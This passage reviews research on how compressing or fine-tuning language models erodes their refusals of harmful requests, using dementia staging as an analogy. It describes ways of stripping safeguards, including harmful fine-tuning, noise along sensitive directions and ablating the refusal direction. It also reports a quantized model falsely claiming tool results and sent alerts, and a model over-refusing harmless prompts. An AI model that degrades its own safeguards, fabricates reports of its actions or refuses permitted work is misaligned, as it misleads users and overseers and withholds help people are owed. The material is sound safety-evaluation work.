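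Recovery also means something different in a model. A patient studies list B again, whereas only the text given to a model changes during a conversation. If a build failed to recover, that would therefore show that earlier text influences it too strongly, not that it has trouble learning.

The proposal would need the kind of validation LASSI-L has had. Researchers compared LASSI-L scores with spinal fluid and blood tests, then followed patients to see who developed dementia. For models, researchers could run the recovery test on a range of builds that look equally good on plain requests, then check whether the builds that recover poorly also fail more often on new jailbreaks or in other languages. If those builds don't fail more often, the test adds nothing to the simpler loads.

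## Tests that add more damage

A tester can also keep the prompts the same and increase the damage in steps, to see how much it takes to change the model's behaviour. A doctor could not do this to a patient, but a tester can damage a cheap copy of the model and keep the original intact.

### Building a ladder of damage

The simplest version is a bit-width ladder, a series of builds of one original at, for example, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 bits:

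1. Make every build directly from the 16-bit original, with the same method, program and calibration text.
2. Run the same paired comparison with the original for every build, on harmful requests, harmless requests and a quality test.
3. Measure the size of each build's weight error and plot the results against it.
4. Find the first build whose loss exceeds the tolerance, then test smaller steps around it.

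Plotting refusals against the number of bits is misleading. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error, so a loss proportional to the error looks like a sudden drop. In this invented example, a model's refusal rate falls by half a percentage point for each unit of error.

| Bits | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (8-bit build = 1) | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
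| Refusals lost (points) | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

Going from 3 bits to 2 adds as much loss as all the earlier steps combined, but each unit of error adds the same amount of loss throughout. This step would be a real cliff only if doubling the error much more than doubled the loss.

The ladder gives an estimate of how close a build is to failing:

distance to failure = error at which behaviour fails / error of the build to be released

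Suppose the company wants to release a 4-bit build, and the 3-bit build passes but the 2-bit build fails. The distance is then between 2 and 4. To narrow it down, the tester can multiply the 4-bit rounding error by 2.5 or 3 and add it to the original weights, as Kaya did with multipliers of 0.5 and 2.

It also matters whether refusals or quality fail first. If refusals fail while the quality score still looks normal, the loss is hidden from an ordinary check, which would reject the build if quality collapsed first.

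### Tool use in Polish

In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three models in six GGUF formats of decreasing precision. Bielik 11B and PLLuM 8B come from different model families, and Bielik-Minitron 7B is a pruned and distilled descendant of the Bielik line. The models received requests in Polish and had to call weather tools whose names and settings were in English. A program checked the calls and the final answers, so the test needed no judge. The table shows the percentage of 67 tasks that each model completed in each format.

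| Format | Bielik 11B | Bielik-Minitron 7B | PLLuM 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 80.6 | 44.8 | 19.4 |
| Q6_K | 83.6 | 46.3 | 17.9 |
| Q5_K_M | 74.6 | 52.2 | 10.4 |
| Q4_K_M | 53.7 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| Q3_K_M | 71.6 | 46.3 | 22.4 |
| Q2_K | 4.5 | 14.9 | 1.5 |

All three models collapsed between Q3_K_M and Q2_K (McNemar's test, p < 0.001 for each). Because the models differ so much in ability and origin, Prejzner attributes the point of collapse to the formats rather than to any one model.

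Above the cliff, none of the curves falls steadily. Bielik 11B did worse at Q4_K_M than at Q3_K_M, although the dip was not significant once Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of tests. A tester who stopped at the first bad result would have misplaced the threshold.

A scoring fault had the same effect in an earlier version of the benchmark. Some correct answers had two decimal places, so a model that rounded an intermediate result to one decimal place failed even though its method was right. This made the cliff seem to lie between 4 and 3 bits. After Prejzner changed the tasks so that rounding made no difference, the drop between 4 and 3 bits was no longer significant, and the cliff turned out to be one step lower.

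Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, use a simple formula to find where a collapse begins. They compare the score A at each level of damage with its two neighbours:

bend = A(next level) − 2 × A(this level) + A(previous level)

Their rule places the start of the collapse at the first level where the bend is below −0.5. For Bielik-Minitron at Q3_K_M, the bend is 14.9 − 2 × 46.3 + 50.7, or −27.0, so the rule correctly identifies the start of the collapse. But it would already have flagged Bielik 11B at Q6_K, where the bend is −12.0. With only 67 tasks, scores jump by several points by chance, so a tester needs a much larger cut-off, based on the noise floor.

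The cliff also occurs at a higher precision than the name Q2_K suggests, because a Q2_K file can use more than 3 bits per weight. Ferrara's much larger Qwen model kept most of its general knowledge at 1.1 bits. That test was easier than a chain of tool calls, but the result suggests that Prejzner's threshold does not apply to every model and task.

The models failed in different ways at Q2_K. Bielik-Minitron usually worked through several steps before it failed. Bielik 11B answered at once without calling a tool in 37 of its 64 failures. All but one of those answers gave a temperature or forecast, or said an alert had been sent, when no tool had produced that result. In 15 cases it repeated the temperature from an example in its instructions. Falsely reporting that an alert was sent could be dangerous, but Prejzner did not test refusals.

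### Other cliffs in capability

Factual recall also fails abruptly beyond a certain level of compression. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) reports that accuracy fell gradually from 16 bits to 4 and then dropped to zero at 2 bits. At 4 bits, the right answer usually remained among the models' top few candidates, even when it was no longer first. At 2 bits, it typically ranked in the thousands, and the models produced common words and punctuation, such as "the" and full stops. The paper therefore treats the 2-bit failure as a different kind of failure from the 4-bit one.

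Liu and colleagues found similar sudden drops in pruned image classifiers. Sudden drops in capability are well documented but rarely hidden, because a model that only writes "the" will fail any quality check. A loss of refusals might go unnoticed if it happens earlier, while the model still writes well.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, looked for such a collapse by adding random noise to the weights of four chat models. Their ladder has four steps:

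1. Draw a random number for every weight in the model. Together these numbers form a direction in weight space, the space with one dimension for each weight.
2. Rescale the numbers in each layer so that their overall size equals that of the layer's weights.
3. Multiply them by α, which runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and add them to the original weights. At α = 0.25, the noise is a quarter as large as the weights.
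4. At each value of α, send the model 80 harmful requests and record the attack success rate.

The attack success rate barely changed close to the original weights, then rose almost all at once further away. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original model the "safety basin".

The model could stop refusing harmful requests while still writing fluently. With noise added in one direction at α = −0.25, Llama 2 7B solved a simple arithmetic problem but also wrote a guide to creating viruses. With the sign of the noise reversed, at α = 0.25, it refused the harmful request but misread the arithmetic problem. At ±0.5 it produced gibberish.

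Part of the measured sharp drop in safety could be an artefact, because Peng and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it was gibberish. But they found a similar basin when they scored replies with the classifier Llama Guard 2, and Llama 2 remained fluent until α was about 0.4, so gibberish can't explain the whole effect.

### Scoring the basin with VISAGE

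Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE. With S as the attack success rate in per cent:

VISAGE = average of (100 − S), over the sampled models for which S is below 100

The VISAGE score is an average over three random directions. A higher score means the original model and copies of it with added noise are safer. The table compares VISAGE with the attack success rate of the undamaged models on 520 harmful requests.

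| Model | Attack success rate | VISAGE | VISAGE without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38% | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.19% | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 1.15% | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 2.5% | 77.4 | 73.6 |

An ordinary test barely separates these models because all of them refuse nearly everything. Adding damage reveals larger differences, much as two people with the same memory score can have different levels of cognitive reserve. The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. An earlier version of Mistral 7B scored 74.1 with a system prompt and 20.8 without one, so testers need to keep the prompt fixed.

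The formula is a weak measure of the distance to failure because it leaves out models for which every attack succeeds. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.4 and another only up to α = 0.1, and each complies with everything beyond its own limit. Both would score 100. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and suggest width as a further measure. Width is more useful for finding the distance to failure.

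There is little evidence that VISAGE predicts how a model will respond to other kinds of damage. Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Vicuna on ten harmful examples, and the attack success rate rose to 85.2% in Llama 2 and 89.2% in Vicuna. Llama 2 had the higher VISAGE score and the lower attack success rate, but the difference in attack success was small, and two models are too few to validate a score.

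### What later work changed

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as safety. Peng and colleagues had thought that only safety had a basin, because scores on three knowledge tests changed more gradually as they added noise to Llama 2. In the Llama and Qwen models that Chen, Wei and colleagues tested, the safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge. In a Mistral model it was much narrower, so the model could stop refusing harmful requests well before it lost general ability.

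Chen and colleagues also found that basins grow with model size. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights degraded smoothly, while larger models had a flat region with steep edges. Peng and colleagues likewise found a wider safety basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version.

The flat bottom of the basin depends on how researchers score the model. It appeared when Chen and colleagues marked each generated answer as right or wrong, but the curve was smooth when they used likelihood. We would expect this difference if noise shrinks margins continuously and a decision changes only when its margin reaches zero. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because inside the basin the models often reworded their answers without changing the conclusion. But the choice between two wordings may have a smaller margin than the choice between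 two answers.

### Why surviving random noise does not clear a build

Noise tests seem to offer a quicker way to judge whether a compressed model is safe. If weights follow a normal distribution and each group has 32 of them, round-to-nearest produces an error about 8% as large as the weights at 4 bits, 17% at 3 bits and 35% at 2 bits. Llama 2 gave the virus guide when the noise was 25% as large as the weights, which is between the 3-bit and 2-bit errors. This might suggest that any 4-bit build of Llama 2 is safely inside the basin.

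That conclusion would hold only if rounding error behaved like random noise. In Kaya's tests, the actual rounding error shifted behaviour, but random errors of the same average size did not.

The geometry of weight space explains how this can happen. Suppose that a refusal is sensitive to movement in one particular direction. In a model with n weights, random noise of size R typically moves the model in that direction by only:

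R / √n

In a model with 7 billion weights, random noise of size R moves the model about 0.000012 × R along the sensitive direction. A structured error of the same size that has a cosine similarity of 0.01 with that direction moves it 0.01 × R, more than 800 times as far. A model can therefore tolerate a large amount of random noise and still fail after a small error along the sensitive direction.

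Chen and colleagues searched for the worst direction and found that all the abilities they measured collapsed at the smallest step they tested in that direction. For one Qwen model and a small amount of noise, they were 99% confident that more than 90% of random directions left its safety score unchanged. These results are compatible because a random direction is extremely unlikely to be close to the worst one.

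In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar asymmetry. They defined the "alignment direction" as the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base model. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserved safety, while moving them in directions produced by harmful training quickly destroyed it. They call the region of weights where the model stays safe a "narrow safety basin".

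They also report that the harmful directions are almost at right angles to the alignment direction. The same is true of almost every direction in a space with billions of dimensions, including the random ones that Peng and colleagues found to be safe, so the angle alone can't explain the harm. The result does show that an average over random directions can greatly overstate a model's reserve against a particular kind of damage.

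Rounding error is neither random nor the worst possible error, so a build must pass tests with its own rounding error. Noise tests are more useful for comparing original models, since a model that loses its refusals after very little noise deserves extra caution.

### Sudden and gradual loss of refusals

The best evidence for sudden collapses in refusal comes from rounding a model's activations while leaving its weights unchanged. A language model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports what happened when eleven chat models stored this cache with fewer bits. The table shows the share of the original model's refusals, on a set of 520 harmful requests, that turned into compliance.

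| Model | Bits in the cache | Refusals lost | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1,803 times the original's at 6 bits |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | 1.03 times the original's |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 51.6% | Clearly higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 1.7% | Rose to 31.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% | Collapsed as well |

Gemma had lost only 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits, and the noise model can't explain such a large jump at 2 bits. Going from 3 bits to 2 makes this quantizer's rounding step 2.3 times as wide, which should raise a flip rate of 0.8% to about 15% if all the margins are equal. Even very strong noise can't flip more than half of a model's refusals if it pushes equally in both directions, so something must have pushed Gemma systematically towards compliance.

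Two people labelled a sample of replies without knowing which model or precision had produced them, and counted gibberish as refusal. Their labels gave almost the same loss for Gemma as the classifier's, so the collapse was not just gibberish mistaken for compliance.

A basic quality check would have rejected the two models with the most severe safety losses, Qwen and Gemma, because perplexity rose sharply in Qwen and fell sharply in Gemma. Mistral is the clearest case of hidden loss, and it lost about one refusal in seven. Llama shows the reverse pattern, since its perplexity became much worse but it lost almost no refusals.

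Some models declined more gradually. Mixtral, a larger model with 47 billion weights, lost 10.2% of its refusals at 4 bits and 93.1% at 2 bits. Severe damage can also increase over-refusal. With a 2-bit cache, Yi 9B largely lost the ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refused 85.2% of harmless prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused.

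Kaya cites Shahani and colleagues' *Noise injection systemically degrades large language model safety guardrails* (2025) for the finding that adding noise directly to a model's activations also erodes safety behaviour. But they did not match the noise to the error of any quantizer, so their result doesn't show how much safety behaviour a particular build would lose.

The evidence for a safety cliff is weaker for rounded weights. Kaya's results followed a nearly straight line up to twice the 4-bit error, and Ferrara's model refused plainly harmful requests as often at 1.1 bits as at 16. Neither result rules out a cliff in other models, and Kaya's tests at increasing levels of error used mainly borderline prompts. A tester needs both borderline and plainly harmful requests to see the whole curve.

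### Fine-tuning as a second injury

Companies often change a model twice. They may fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on examples of their own task, and also compress it. To find out how the two changes interact, a tester needs four versions: the original, a version with only the fine-tuning, one with only the compression, and one with both. If "loss" means the drop in refusal rate from the original, then:

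interaction = loss from both − (loss from fine-tuning + loss from compression)

A positive result means the harms compound, zero means they add, and a negative result means they partly cancel. A result can also be negative because the first change left few refusals for the second to remove.

The margin calculation shows how the harms from fine-tuning and compression could compound, even if a test after fine-tuning finds no loss. Suppose the original model refuses every request with a margin of 3. Fine-tuning uses up half of this reserve, leaving margins of 1.5, but changes no decisions, so its measured loss is zero. Compression with σ = 1 would then flip 6.7% of the fine-tuned model's refusals, compared with 0.1% of the original's.

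Benign fine-tuning seems to use up reserve. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on 3,000 ordinary instructions chosen at random from a public collection. The VISAGE score of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 78.5 to 57.0, and its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. In Llama 3.1 8B, VISAGE fell from 67.7 to 52.8 and attack success rose from 3.2% to 9.8%. Bach and colleagues did not then quantize the models, so it remains untested whether quantization would remove more refusals from the fine-tuned versions than from the originals.

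Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, so a tester has to measure it separately. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that safety generally worsened in the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the end, two 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before, and a 4-billion-weight Qwen model was safer. A tester who compared only the original model with the final compressed one might blame compression for a loss that fine-tuning caused, or miss a loss from compression that fine-tuning had offset.

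### Fine-tuning a model that is already quantized

Many developers quantize a model before fine-tuning it. In QLoRA, they freeze the quantized model and train small additional matrices, called adapters, on top of it. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, warns that aggressive schemes such as 4-bit QLoRA can substantially weaken safety and make models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Le proposes repairing the adapters by projecting them back towards directions in weight space associated with safe behaviour, and keeping the parts most important for safety at higher precision. Because QLoRA combines quantization with fine-tuning, a loss of safety after QLoRA could come from either or both.

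*Q-resafe* (2025) allows a partial comparison, because it reports QLoRA at two precisions after training on harmful examples. These are the attack success rates in one set of results:

| Harmful training examples | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit QLoRA | 83.2% | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 85.3% | 94.2% | 95.7% |

In a second set, the 4-bit rates were 0.3 to 2.4 points higher than the 8-bit rates, so the lower precision added little to the damage from fine-tuning. But this is a poor test of compounding, because the models had few refusals left to lose after harmful training. Fine-tuning on ordinary data would be more informative, since it leaves most refusals in place.

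Quantization could undo some of the harm done by earlier fine-tuning. The unlearning experiments showed that rounding can reverse the effects of recent training, so it might also reverse training that weakened refusals. *Q-realign* (2026) uses a quantization step designed to restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged.

### Stacking two kinds of compression

An operator may run a 4-bit model with a compressed KV cache, which adds a second source of error. If the two errors are independent and shift a refusal margin with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the combined standard deviation is:

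σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Two errors together can flip firm refusals more often than the sum of their separate rates, but weak refusals less often. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their combined standard deviation is about 1.41. For a refusal with a margin of 3, each error alone causes a flip 0.13% of the time and both together 1.7%, more than six times the sum. With a margin of 0.5, each alone causes a flip 30.9% of the time and both together 36.2%, well below the sum of about 62%.

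Compressing the cache alone can make a model refuse less, even at 8 bits. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Qwen2.5 7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit cache format in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and 7.1% with a more precise one. If a tester approves a build with a 16-bit cache and the operator later compresses the cache, users will run a version that the tester did not test.

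Prejzner's two Bielik models provide a rough test of pruning and quantization together. At Q8_0, the pruned and distilled 7B model's task completion rate was 36 percentage points lower than the 11B model's. Going from Q8_0 to Q3_K_M lowered the larger model's rate by 9 points and raised the smaller model's by 1.5. Both rates fell sharply at the next quantization step, to a third of the Q8_0 level for the smaller model and about a twentieth for the larger one. Pruning and distillation had lowered the smaller model's ability without making it more sensitive to quantization, at least in these tool-use tasks.

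## Internal measurements as early signs of damage

Testers who add damage in steps learn where a behaviour fails only once it has failed. Doctors look for early signs of the disease itself using biomarkers, which are measurements from brain scans and tests of blood or spinal fluid. Similar measurements inside a compressed model could show that its refusals were weakening before any of its replies changed.

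### Staging a disease separately from its symptoms

Under criteria from 1984, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from symptoms alone, after ruling out other causes. Kobayashi, Hirata and colleagues (2026), in *The 2024 NIA-AA biological definition of Alzheimer’s disease*, explain that a diagnosis based on symptoms comes late, because amyloid builds up long before thinking declines. Other diseases can also produce the same symptoms. The 2024 criteria therefore define the disease by its biology. One abnormal result on any of several tests for amyloid or an early form of tau is enough for a diagnosis, even in a person with no symptoms. Jack (2025), in *Revised Criteria for Diagnosis and Staging of Alzheimer’s Disease*, adds that regulators have now approved treatments that target the disease process itself.

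The criteria give each patient a biological stage and a clinical stage. *Validating the Amyloid Cascade Through the Revised Criteria* sets out how the two should match:

| Biological stage | Protein deposits | Expected clinical stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | Amyloid only | 1: no impairment |
| B | Tau in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory | 2: subtle impairment |
| C | Moderate tau in the neocortex, most of the brain's outer layer | 3: mild impairment |
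| D | Severe tau in the neocortex | 4 to 6: dementia |

A person at biological stage C with no symptoms may have cognitive reserve, while a person at stage A with dementia probably has something else wrong as well. *Evaluation of the Revised Criteria for Biological and Clinical Staging* found in two groups of patients that people with worse symptoms than expected for their biological stage were more likely to have small blood vessel disease or deposits of alpha-synuclein, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease.

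An early biomarker isn't necessarily a good measure of how far a disease has advanced. Amyloid is the first to appear, but Kobayashi and colleagues note that it levels off by the time of mild impairment. Researchers also disagree about what an abnormal result means. According to the review *Alzheimer's disease*, an International Working Group holds that people with abnormal biomarkers but no impairment are only at risk of the disease.

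The total error that compression introduces into a model's weights is a poor guide to which of its decisions will change. A better internal measurement for refusal would change before the model stops refusing harmful requests, stay stable in compressed models that keep refusing them, and have a danger threshold that the auditor knows in advance.

### Retained capability and the pruning cliff

The closest match to hidden brain damage comes from a study of pruning. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the smallest weights from a range of models in steps. After each step they measured the loss, which is a measure of how badly the model predicts correct answers in mathematics, coding and question answering. Loss is given in nats, and a rise of 1 nat makes each correct token about 2.7 times less probable on average. The table shows the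 rise in loss on mathematics.

| Share of weights kept | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 1.31 | 5.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 2.21 | 7.00 | 19.77 |

The Qwen model lost almost nothing until 30% of its weights were gone, then deteriorated fast. To find out what was happening before the cliff, Cheng and colleagues looked for coordinates (individual numbers inside the model) that were prominent for one capability and not for the others. Their measure, retention, is the share of these that are still prominent after pruning:

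retention = coordinates still prominent after pruning / coordinates prominent in the original

Retention fell smoothly from the first pruning steps, while the loss was still flat. The loss rose sharply once retention fell below a critical value of about 0.04 to 0.10 in Gemma models and 0.13 to 0.23 in Qwen. By the time performance collapsed, 77% to 96% of the coordinates had therefore stopped being prominent. The threshold model of dementia predicts this pattern.

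Cheng and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because it covers only three models from two families. With so few models, they could check whether the critical value holds across sizes in only one family. The ranges are also wide, so a Qwen model with a retention of 0.20 might be close to the cliff or already past it. To learn the critical value for a new family, a tester would have to prune a model until it collapsed, and by then an ordinary test would have found the cliff too. The study measured capability rather than safety, so it doesn't show whether refusals have a similar critical value.

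Another measurement in the same study did produce forecasts. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, so multiplying it by the planned changes gives an estimate of the damage:

predicted change in loss = sum over all weights of (gradient × planned change)

The formula needs only the original model and a list of the weights to remove. With 30% of Qwen3 4B's weights removed, it predicted that the model's loss on question answering would fall by 0.83 nats, and the loss fell by 0.79. Across 108 cases of mild pruning, the formula correctly predicted whether the loss would rise or fall 67.6% of the time. Near the point of collapse, however, its forecasts were wrong by orders of magnitude, even with a second-order correction, so testers can't use a model's response to slight damage to predict where it will collapse.

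### The depth at which a decision forms

Removing whole layers also causes a sudden collapse. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, traced it to the depth at which a model settles on an answer. Normally a model's scores for the next token come only from its last layer. Shi and colleagues calculated scores from every layer on multiple-choice questions, and averaged the margin at each depth:

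margin at a layer = average of (score of the correct option − score of the best wrong option)

The margin was negative in the early layers (the "silent phase"), then jumped above zero and stayed there (the "decisive phase"). The jump came at layer 18 in Llama 3 8B, layer 19 in Llama 2 7B and layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. That left about 40% of the network after the jump in the Llama models, but only 17% in Qwen.

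Models with a later jump collapsed after losing a smaller share of their layers (correlation −0.96 across combinations of model and task). A tester can measure the jump in the original model, so it could give a warning before anyone removes a layer. But there were only three models, two of them similar Llamas, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between Llama and Qwen.

Shi and colleagues argue that late layers are largely redundant, but that removing layers from the silent phase stops the decision from forming. Their pruning method removed layers from the decisive phase first, so the model had already lost many layers when pruning reached the silent phase. The total number of layers removed could explain the collapse equally well.

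Removing one layer at a time separates these explanations better, but the results are mixed. On a set of school science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 72.3% without layer 17, just before the jump, and 82.7% without layer 19, just after it. But it scored 82.8% without layer 16, which is also in the silent phase, so not every layer before the jump is as important as layer 17.

The study also shows why a tester should measure activations at the token where the model chooses its answer. With half the layers removed, models could no longer answer the questions, but the average activations of their remaining layers still closely resembled those of deep layers in the original. A general similarity check would therefore have missed the damage. In Llama 3 8B, the last remaining layer was on average most similar to layer 24 of the original, but at the answer token it was most similar to layer 9.

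By contrast, the margin at the last layer shrank steadily in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-4B as pruning continued, before it turned negative. The shrinking margin was therefore a sign of lost reserve while the models were still choosing correctly. A tester could track the refusal margin in the same way, although this study did not measure refusals.

### The refusal direction under compression

The best-known internal measurement of refusal is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found it in two Llama models and their compressed versions as follows:

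1. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through the model and recorded its activations at each layer, at several token positions.
2. At each layer and position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. The result is a candidate direction.
3. They tested the candidates on new instructions and kept the most effective one. Removing it from the activations should make the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

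The third step shows that the direction helps to control refusal and doesn't merely accompany it. Chhabra and Khalili then compared the directions before and after compression, using cosine similarity:

| Model | 8-bit | AWQ | Pruned builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.34 to 0.54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.73 to 0.90 |

One study concludes that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because they keep the original model's refusal direction. However, it measured attack success only in the pruned builds, so its results can't show that a quantized build with the same direction refuses as often as the original. In Kadadekar's tests, builds that had lost many refusals kept almost the same direction.

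The way the direction is calculated helps to explain this. Let r be the original's direction, and let e₁ and e₂ be the average errors that compression adds to the activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The build's direction is then:

r′ = r + e₁ − e₂

If compression shifts all activations by the same amount, e₁ and e₂ cancel and the direction stays the same. Suppose harmful requests average 6 along the direction, harmless ones average 1, and the model refuses anything above 4. If compression lowers every position by 1.5, the two averages are still 5 apart. But a harmful request that was at 5 is now at 3.5, so the model answers it.

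A tester could instead measure each request's position along the direction (its projection), but Kaya found that projections also shifted in builds whose behaviour did not change.

A changed direction isn't a reliable warning either. The next table covers the pruned builds. Wanda is a pruning method that uses calibration text to judge which weights matter. The attack adds a string designed to defeat refusals.

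| Pruned build | Similarity to original direction | Attack success, original | Attack success, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Wanda with refusals as calibration text | 0.35 | 9% | 13% |
| Llama 2, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.54 | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 2, smallest weights removed | 0.34 | 9% | 35% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with refusals as calibration text | 0.73 | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.90 | 1% | 13% |

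In both models, the Wanda build whose direction had changed less was easier to attack. Some of the apparent change may also come from the method, because in four of the five pruned builds the most effective direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original. The fifth build, where the layer and token position were the same, had the highest similarity.

Measuring a single direction may also leave out part of the mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, cites one finding that many directions can control refusal, and another that a separate direction represents whether a request is harmful. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while leaving the signal of harm intact. A tester who measures only refusal or only the harm signal could therefore miss damage to the other.

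### A diagnostic for the KV cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, which reported sudden losses of refusals when models stored their intermediate results with fewer bits, also proposes a way to diagnose them. Each stored result is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a channel. A few channels, called outliers, have a much wider range than the rest. If one scale covers a whole layer, the outliers set the rounding step for every channel. The diagnosis starts from this problem, which a single large weight also causes in ordinary quantization.

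Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 20 and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 2. With 3 bits, a shared scale has a step of 20 / 7, or about 2.9. This is wider than the smaller channel's whole range, so rounding removes most of its signal. With its own scale, the smaller channel would have a step of about 0.29.

The diagnostic measures how much separate scales would help:

1. Round the cache of one layer at a time to the intended number of bits, keep the other layers at 16 bits, and count lost refusals on at least 50 prompts. The layer that causes the largest loss is the critical layer.
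2. Count how many other layers also cause substantial losses by themselves.
3. At the critical layer, compare a shared scale with separate scales for each channel, using 20 prompts.
4. Choose a repair based on the results.

The third step gives a score called Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales / refusals lost with a shared scale)

In Qwen2.5 7B, rounding the first layer's cache with a shared scale removed 68.8% of refusals. Separate scales would have prevented 54.5% of that loss (the PCR), but about 31% of refusals would still have been lost.

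The paper describes three ways for refusals to fail:

- In "outlier-crushes-safety", refusal depends on narrow channels that the shared step wipes out. Separate scales restore them, so PCR is high.
- In "outlier-as-safety", refusal depends on the outliers themselves. They already have a suitable step, so separate scales barely help and PCR is low.
- In "multi-layer dilution", refusal depends on many layers, so repairing one of them leaves most of the damage in place.

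A formula shows why PCR separates the first two. The variance of rounding error is proportional to the square of the step, and the step is proportional to the range. If R is the widest range in the layer and S is the range of a channel that matters for refusal, separate scales reduce that channel's squared error by:

1 − S² / R²

With R = 20, the reduction is 99% when S = 2 and about 10% when S = 19. However, none of the eleven models was a clear case of outlier-as-safety. The paper counts a PCR below 30% as low, and the lowest PCR among them was 50%.

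The choice of repair made a large difference. One repair keeps the most important layers at 16 bits, and another gives each group of 64 channels its own scale. The table shows the share of refusals lost on 520 harmful requests.

| Model | Bits | No repair | First two layers at 16 bits | Scale for every 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 90.3% | 1.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
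| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 92.0% | 79.2% | 2.7% |

The right repair recovered about 97% of the lost refusals in Qwen and Gemma but only 52% in Mistral. The diagnosis took about 35 minutes of processor time per model, and most repairs used 3% to 7% more cache memory. Phi-3.5-mini needed 47% more because the repair kept its first 15 layers at 16 bits.

The researchers also tried the diagnostic on OLMo 2 7B, from a model family they had not used in developing it. The model's PCR was 100%, which pointed to separate scales for groups of channels, and this repair recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals. This was a real prediction but an easy one, because the same repair was recommended for seven of the nine main models. A tester who always chose it would have been right for eight of the ten models.

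The written rule also leaves room for judgement. It recommends combining the two repairs for a PCR between 30% and 70%, but the paper lists only the first repair for Qwen2.5 7B and only the second for Yi 9B, although both models fell in this range. Twenty prompts can also be too few. Gemma's critical layer lost only 5.4% of refusals, about one in 20 prompts, and the paper recommends using 50 prompts for models with so few losses.

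PCR is only partly an internal measurement, because it involves damaging a layer and counting how many refusals the model loses. It also doesn't show how many bits a model needs. Llama 3.1 8B had a lower PCR than Mistral (70.0% against 76.9%), but at 4 bits it lost 0.8% of its refusals, a far smaller share than Mistral lost.

The layer scan does show how widely refusal is spread through a network. In Qwen2.5 7B, damage to the first layer alone removed most refusals, while in Yi 9B, 33 of the 48 layers each removed more than 10% when damaged. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, a conference version of the study by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, suggests that this could settle the dispute over whether refusal has one direction or many, with models lying at different points between the two. It attributes a model's position to its later training, not its architecture.

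### Readings that came before the failure

Researchers have tested only one of these measurements, PCR, on a model outside their original set. It predicted which repair would work, not whether refusals would fail. The depth at which a decision forms could give a warning before compression, but the evidence so far is a correlation in three models. Gradient forecasts gave real predictions for mild pruning but failed where a warning would matter most. Capability retention fell before performance did, but its critical values come from models that researchers had already pruned to collapse. The refusal direction helps explain how a model refuses, but its similarity to the original model's direction has not separated safe quantized builds from unsafe ones.

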